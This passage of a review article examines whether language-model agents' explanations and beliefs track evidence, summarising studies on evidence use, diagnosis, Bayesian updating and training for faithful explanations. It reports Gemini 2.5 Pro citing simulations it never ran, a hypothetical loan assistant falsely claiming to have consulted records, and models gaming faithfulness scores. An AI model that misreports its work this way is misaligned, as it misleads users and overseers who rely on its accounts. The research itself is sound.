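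These rates come from a sample of 626 traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgements in each trace, then drew arrows between related ones, with a supporting quotation for each arrow. A program searched the resulting graphs for patterns and counted a piece of evidence as ignored if the agent had collected it but no arrow showed the agent using it.

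This procedure probably overestimates how much evidence agents ignored. A single unused result marks a whole trace, and everything a tool returns counts as evidence, so agents that use more tools have more chances to fail. Claude looked at 20 messages at a time, so it could miss that an agent used a piece of evidence much later. Claude was also told to leave out any arrow it was unsure about, and this measure counts missing arrows.

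| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| revised a belief after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude made the most tool calls, which may be why it appears to ignore evidence more often than GPT-OSS-120B. The 26 per cent is the share of all traces that contain a revision after a refutation, including traces in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it is not the rate at which agents revise refuted hypotheses. Unresolved contradictions are a clearer sign of a belief that doesn't respond to evidence, and they appeared in less than a quarter of each model's traces. The paper's appendix gives conflicting figures. There, Claude and GPT-4o each ignored evidence in 88 per cent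 of traces and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in only 4 and 1 per cent respectively.

Three experts checked the coding of 25 traces and agreed with Claude 95.7 per cent of the time. But they were reviewing labels that Claude had already assigned. Because they accepted nearly all of them, they would often agree with each other by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.07 between the experts, although a version adjusted for such lopsided data gave 0.85. Reviewing the arrows that Claude drew is also a poor way to find the ones it missed.

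*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower question with better validation. It tests whether the documents a search agent found support the factual content of each reasoning step. Three experts independently coded 190 traces with a kappa of 0.81, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs with a kappa of 0.75.

Support is not the same as dependence, however. With the matching loan records, the employment assistant's claims about default would pass this test too.

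### Curing a fault without finding it

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, tried to find where agents go wrong between collecting evidence and drawing a conclusion. The agents investigate simulated organisms that have 20 genes with made-up names, three external signals and three measurable traits. Each sick organism has one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent can run up to 31 experiments in which it raises, lowers or blocks genes or switches on signals. It must commit to a diagnosis before it can test a treatment.

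The table shows the scores of seven models on 20 organisms of medium difficulty.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 10% |

A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis because changing another gene further down the causal chain can cancel the effects of the fault. A successful action is therefore weak evidence that the agent's causal belief is true.

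Within each model, sessions with more experiments were no more likely to end in a correct diagnosis. The evidence needed seemed to be available. In a wider set of 60 organisms, 43 had at least one rival explanation that fitted the first readings but that an available experiment could rule out. In 91 per cent of the sessions on these 43, the agent ran at least one experiment that could separate the true fault from a rival, but it diagnosed only 30 per cent of those cases correctly.

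That contrast overstates how much the agents overlooked. One such result may rule out one rival but not others. The researchers also knew the full gene network when they identified the informative experiments, while the agents had to work it out. Even a perfect reasoner with the same results might sometimes have reached the wrong diagnosis, and unlike STOCKTAKE, the study has no such reasoner for comparison.

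The follow-up tests are more revealing. In them, all seven models received the same real experimental records, nearly all from Opus 4.6, with varying amounts of help.

| What the model received | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One informative result, two possible faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible faults and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
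| The full record only | 37–77% |

The models could find an informative result among about 22 experiments and draw the right conclusion from it if they were told what results each of the two faults would produce. When they had to work that out themselves, some did little better than guessing.

The models were also poor at recognising when a result could not distinguish between the two faults. When both faults predicted almost the same reading, models correctly answered "undetermined" only 30 to 53 per cent of the time. They usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer, even though a well-grounded belief should not change in response to noise.

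### Exact updating when the predictions are known

Some models can revise their beliefs almost perfectly under the right conditions. In one test in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a model must decide which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the starting probability of each class and formulas for how likely each experimental result is if the protein belongs to that class. The model chooses up to six experiments and, after each one, reports its updated probability for every class (its posterior).

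With reasoning switched on, two versions of Gemma 4 and one of Qwen 3.6 reported posteriors close to the exact ones. Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as a program that applied Bayes' rule perfectly. With reasoning switched off, the same models by the end gave the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than the program did, and so did the older Qwen 2.5 32B and Phi-4.

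A harder version has no exact formula, so the model needs to estimate the probabilities by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but couldn't run a simulation, and it reported results from simulations it had never run. Its explanation cited evidence that didn't exist, as the employment assistant's did when it claimed to have consulted the lending records. When the researchers let Gemini run Python code, it ran real simulations and came close to the right posteriors.

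These results are consistent with the failures on the simulated organisms if the hard part is working out what each hypothesis predicts. In the loan calculation above, the predicted default rates of 10 and 30 per cent were given, so only arithmetic remained. The protein test also supplies the formulas. With the organisms, a model has to infer the network before it can predict what a stuck gene would do. The bank's assistant will usually face the same difficulty, because "long employment prevents default" doesn't specify how many borrowers with long employment will default.

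Prior knowledge matters too. Because the protein classes were invented, they gave the models no reason to overrule the data, and neither did the codes that replaced the gene names. The protein prompt also asked directly for updated probabilities, whereas a model in the crystal laboratory could stop without checking its hypothesis against its measurements.

How much the models could reason may also have affected the results. Gogleva and colleagues limited replies about the full records to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and the protein models failed when they couldn't reason at all. The two studies also have no models in common. Testing Gemma 4 on the organism records, or letting Opus 4.6 reason about them at length, would help show how much of the difference comes from the task.

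## Does training for consistency make explanations more trustworthy?

If a bank finds that its loan assistant's statements and actions disagree, it can train the assistant until they agree. There are several ways to make them agree, and a score that measures only agreement gives the bank no reason to prefer one over another.

According to the assistant's explanation, its decisions depend on income and employment but not on postcode. They actually depend on income and postcode. Suppose the bank's records show no link between employment and default. Training could then make the explanation and the decisions consistent in at least three ways.

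| What changes | Causes it states | Causes it acts on | Effect on applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | income, postcode | income, postcode | It still marks down the poor district, but now admits it |
| Both | income | income | Neither postcode nor employment counts against anyone |
| The decisions | income, employment | income, employment | Postcode no longer counts, but short employment does, for no good reason |

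All three versions could score perfectly on fidelity and coverage. An assistant that admits using postcode makes the same decisions as before, but the bank can now see the problem and deal with it. An assistant that starts acting on its claim about employment makes its explanation true, but it is now basing decisions on a false belief.

Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, recommends training in both directions, so that explanations follow behaviour and behaviour follows explanations. For example, developers might train a medical model to say that it ignores users' suggestions, in the hope that it would then ignore them. Li argues that this would make models more predictable, because they would have to rely on mechanisms that people can describe. Li is proposing a research programme and has not yet shown that it works. Even a predictable model can be wrong, like the assistant that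 acts on its false belief about employment.

### Rewarding explanations that match the decision

Most methods tried so far aim to change the explanation and leave the decision alone. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and write several explanations of each answer. They scored each explanation much as CC-SHAP does, then used preference optimisation to favour explanations that drew on the question in the same way as the answer. This improved the match between explanations and answers without lowering accuracy, and the gains carried over to other subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not do as well.

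They also found that rank correlation measured the match more reliably than CC-SHAP's cosine formula, possibly because a single large contribution can dominate the cosine. Suppose income, postcode, employment and debts have shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 in the assistant's answer, and 0.90, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.03 in its explanation. The cosine is 0.96, although postcode contributes almost nothing to the explanation. The rank correlation is only 0.4, because postcode falls from second place to last. Neither measure accounts for what the explanation means, so training on rank correlation could still reward a misleading sentence.

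In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use the counterfactual test to train models, inserting words or hints. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. If adding "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation should mention that word. The model gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed its answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Half the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would average 0.5.

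After this training, the phi score (the correlation between mentions and real influence) rose from near zero to 0.54 for inserted words and 0.66 for hints in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B reached 0.40 and 0.61. The researchers also trained models just to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned this, but still rarely mentioned the insertion in their explanations. The paper gives identical scores for the two training methods on hints, to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

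A more serious problem is that Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answers before training and never updated the record. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old record rather than from better explanations. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its final scores use the original model's decisions or the trained model's. If they use the original model's, a high score shows only that the trained model explains well how it made decisions before training.

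### Explanations that keep up with changing behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a trained model explains its old behaviour or its current behaviour. They asked Qwen3-8B how its response would change if they removed a cue from the prompt. The cue was a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, a first- or third-person framing of a moral dilemma, or a role for a user whose request the model might refuse. The training explanations described the original model, and a penalty discouraged the model from changing its behaviour:

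training loss = error in explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The behaviour changed somewhat anyway, so in some cases an explanation that was right for the original model was wrong for the trained one. In these cases, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for suggested answers, 82 per cent for moral dilemmas and 63 per cent for refusals, although its training had included no explanations of that behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the model's explanations matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour.

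The training explanations don't have to be perfect. When the researchers made a fixed share of them wrong at random, coupling appeared if at least 70 per cent fitted the model's current behaviour, and disappeared at 60 per cent. But 70 per cent can't be a general threshold for how closely the explanations must match the original model, because coupling also survived training on explanations of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53 per cent of cases. The share of explanations that fitted Qwen's own behaviour fell, though, from 88 to 69 per cent.

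Guo and colleagues also taught the model answers to nonsense questions without explaining them. In 90.5 per cent of cases, the model could then say how removing a hint would change its answer. For new nonsense questions, the figure was 79.8 per cent. A model without this extra training predicted the answers only at chance level.

There is also some evidence that the model's answers and explanations share a mechanism. The researchers copied activations from one prompt into another and measured how much the answer and the explanation changed. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. Some correlation is expected wherever the model stores the content of the question, because it needs that content for both tasks. The difference between the two models is therefore more informative than the 0.89 alone.

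If the loan assistant learned to report that it used postcode, coupling could keep that report accurate when later training changed how much postcode affected its decisions. But each of Guo and colleagues' models learned about only one kind of cue, and the question always named that cue, whereas a refused applicant who asks "why?" doesn't list possible causes.

The paper on CHIVE, the system that finds the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, tests training on a wider range of cases. In one version, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B learned to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Both improved on new conversations and on questions with hints, which the training data had not targeted. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 was when reading the same conversations.

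In the other version, the models learned to explain their behaviour in their own words, and the results were much weaker. On the questions with hints, only the larger model improved notably, from 0.59 (close to chance) to 0.68. The explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but made strong models' predictions worse.

A model trained on its own behaviour may learn only what models like it tend to do, without introspecting. To test this, the CHIVE team trained Llama 3.1 8B on Qwen3-8B's behaviour and Qwen on Llama's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. However, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found an advantage for self-prediction in a test with hints, using the same two models, and the CHIVE team could not explain the difference. The introspective coupling result doesn't show that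 a model has an advantage in predicting itself, because Guo and colleagues compared a model's account of its current behaviour with its account of its earlier behaviour, not with the predictions of an outside model trained on the same data.

### Does the model just learn to satisfy the score?

Training a model on a score can raise the score without improving what it was meant to measure. Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways this could happen. The trained models did not copy more of the question into their explanations, which would have been an easy way to mention the right word. But their explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to name an irrelevant word, but they also give the reader less information.

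Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that helped a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. Some questions contained cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. When the first model's reasoning didn't reveal a cue's influence, that model had to rewrite the reasoning to state the influence explicitly, and the rewritten text became training data.

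On questions with cues, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 35 points on a measure that combines detecting real influence with avoiding false alarms. On more general changes to the question, predictions became only 2 points more accurate. The training also didn't help with cues against an answer rather than for it, so the model seems to have learned mainly to report one kind of influence. Hase and Potts also point out that a trained model may defer to the professor as much as before, like the assistant in the loan example that admits using postcode and carries on using it.

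Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the worry directly in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They trained three small models to do well on one measure of faithfulness and then checked the others. Four of the measures edit the model's reasoning in ways that Parcalabescu and Frank also compared, such as cutting it short or adding a mistake. Training on one of these improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons, where chance alone would give about 72.

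Training models to react to added mistakes worsened their scores on harmless rewording in 8 of 12 cases. Harmless rewording should leave the answer unchanged, so we would expect this result if the models had become more sensitive to edits of any kind.

Results were more consistent for another measure, which erases the knowledge behind one reasoning step from the model's parameters and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this measure improved the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons. But all these gains were small. With preference optimisation, the average improvement across all measures was 0.020, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1.

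When a gain doesn't transfer to other measures, the model may be gaming the score it was trained on, or the measures may capture different properties. Either way, a bank shouldn't judge a trained assistant by the score used to train it. In the experiment with edited checklists, training likewise made one model's verdicts match its own checklists far more often but didn't make the verdicts follow edited checklists.

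### Training a car to give consistent reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* applies consistency training to a model that plans a car's path from camera images. The planner describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre and then outputs a path. A second model, a critic called Pinocchio, checks five pairs for consistency: the description against the image, the justification against the description, the manoeuvre against the justification, and the path against both the manoeuvre and the justification.

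In principle, the planner should stay as close as possible to an expert driver's path, on the condition that each pair agrees at least a set share of the time. In practice, the researchers turned that condition into part of the reward:

reward = −(average distance from the expert's path) + sum over the pairs of weight × ln(critic's probability that the pair agrees)

With a weight of 1, the planner's penalty is about 0.1 when the critic gives a pair a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, and 2.3 when the chance is 10 per cent. The researchers also rewarded the planner for using the right format. They trained it on American roads, but the table shows results from about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

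| Training | Path error | Description fits image | Path fits justification | All five pairs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Path only | 4.17 | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Path and similarity to expert reasoning | 4.28 | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Path and critic | 4.32 | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

The critic produced the most consistent reasoning overall, and the path error was only about 4 per cent higher than with training on the path alone. But rewarding similarity to expert reasoning did more to make descriptions fit the image. Of the kinds of consistency tested, this fit comes closest to grounding, because the image is the planner's evidence.

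Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training data and judged the consistency of the results. Its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Even so, a planner trained to score well with this critic may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, and a test judged by Gemini would count them as improvements.

The researchers also changed the evidence by adding hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 images. The planner trained with the critic gave a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6 per cent of these scenes, compared with about 4.5 per cent for the other planners. The improvement over a leading driving model, which the paper describes as 1.6-fold, was from three scenes to five.

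The paper warns that consistency checks can filter out bad reasoning but can't show how the planner chose its path. The planner could choose a path directly from the image and then write reasons to match, like an assistant that scores an applicant directly from the form.

### Making beliefs answer to evidence

Training for consistency would not help the employment assistant, because its statements and actions already agree perfectly. The bank would have to make the assistant's beliefs depend on the lending records. Two systems from 2026 attempt something similar without retraining the language model, by keeping an agent's beliefs in a separate store with rules for when a belief can change.

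Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, present the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent registers each hypothesis with a starting probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence and certifying that the evidence is sound. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below. The registry keeps every step, so a reader can see, for instance, that one hypothesis started at 0.35 and fell to 0.16 after a test.

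The researchers gave GPT-5.5 open questions about which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favours, and why. In three runs on one question, an agent that planned its work without the protocol spent 83 per cent of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. A second agent, which used the protocol, usually updated its beliefs after getting evidence. This difference is partly due to the setup, because only the second agent had a tool for recording updates. The study shows that the protocol produced a better record of the research, but it doesn't show whether the research itself improved, because it doesn't compare the quality of the two agents' conclusions.

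A logged update may not depend on the evidence attached to it, because the agent chooses the new probability and certifies its own evidence. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have been right about these hypotheses or may have tested them too gently. They also describe two refutations that redirected the agent's search, but this is their interpretation of the log. To show that the logged beliefs drove the agent's choices, they would have to change a belief and see whether the agent chose a different next experiment. They could test whether the beliefs follow the evidence by altering a test result.

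*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing whether the stored beliefs affect what the agent does. Its agent writes rules that predict what an action will do under certain conditions. A surprise can suggest a rule, but the rule can't guide decisions until it has passed enough independent tests on different occasions. The agent can run experiments to test a rule, and counterexamples can narrow the rule or remove it.

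In one household task, the agent had to cool a mug. A version without learned rules tried to cool it from across the kitchen, saw that nothing happened and never recovered. EvoBelief had already learned that it needed to stand at the open fridge and finished in ten decisions. The table compares success rates for the same system with and without the influence of learned rules. In the puzzle, the key that opens a door changes halfway through without warning.

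| Test | Without learned rules | With learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 66.4% |
| Household tasks, GPT-5.4 | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| Door puzzle before the key changes, Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% | 78.3% |
| Door puzzle after the key changes, Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 81.7% |

In a simulated reactor laboratory, EvoBelief worked out a hidden numerical law and completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones. Three other agents completed none.

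The change of key resembles the bank's reversed records. When the old rule failed, the agent dropped it and used new experiments to find a replacement, so these beliefs did depend on evidence. Wang and colleagues also ran the puzzle in a mode where the agent ran the same experiments and learned rules but didn't carry out the plans based on those rules. The agent solved the puzzle less often, which is direct evidence that the rules had been changing its actions.

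But the rules work this way because the researchers built the system to enforce them. In three of the four environments, ordinary code applies the rules without calling the language model. The results therefore show that the whole system acts on its recorded beliefs, but not that a language model would act on its stated beliefs without such enforcement.

A bank could still use such a system, and the claim that "long employment prevents default" would not influence lending until tests supported it. To run those tests, the bank would have to lend to some applicants with short employment whom the assistant would have refused, and some of them might default. Wang and colleagues expect that experiments outside simulations will need explicit limits on risk or a person's approval.
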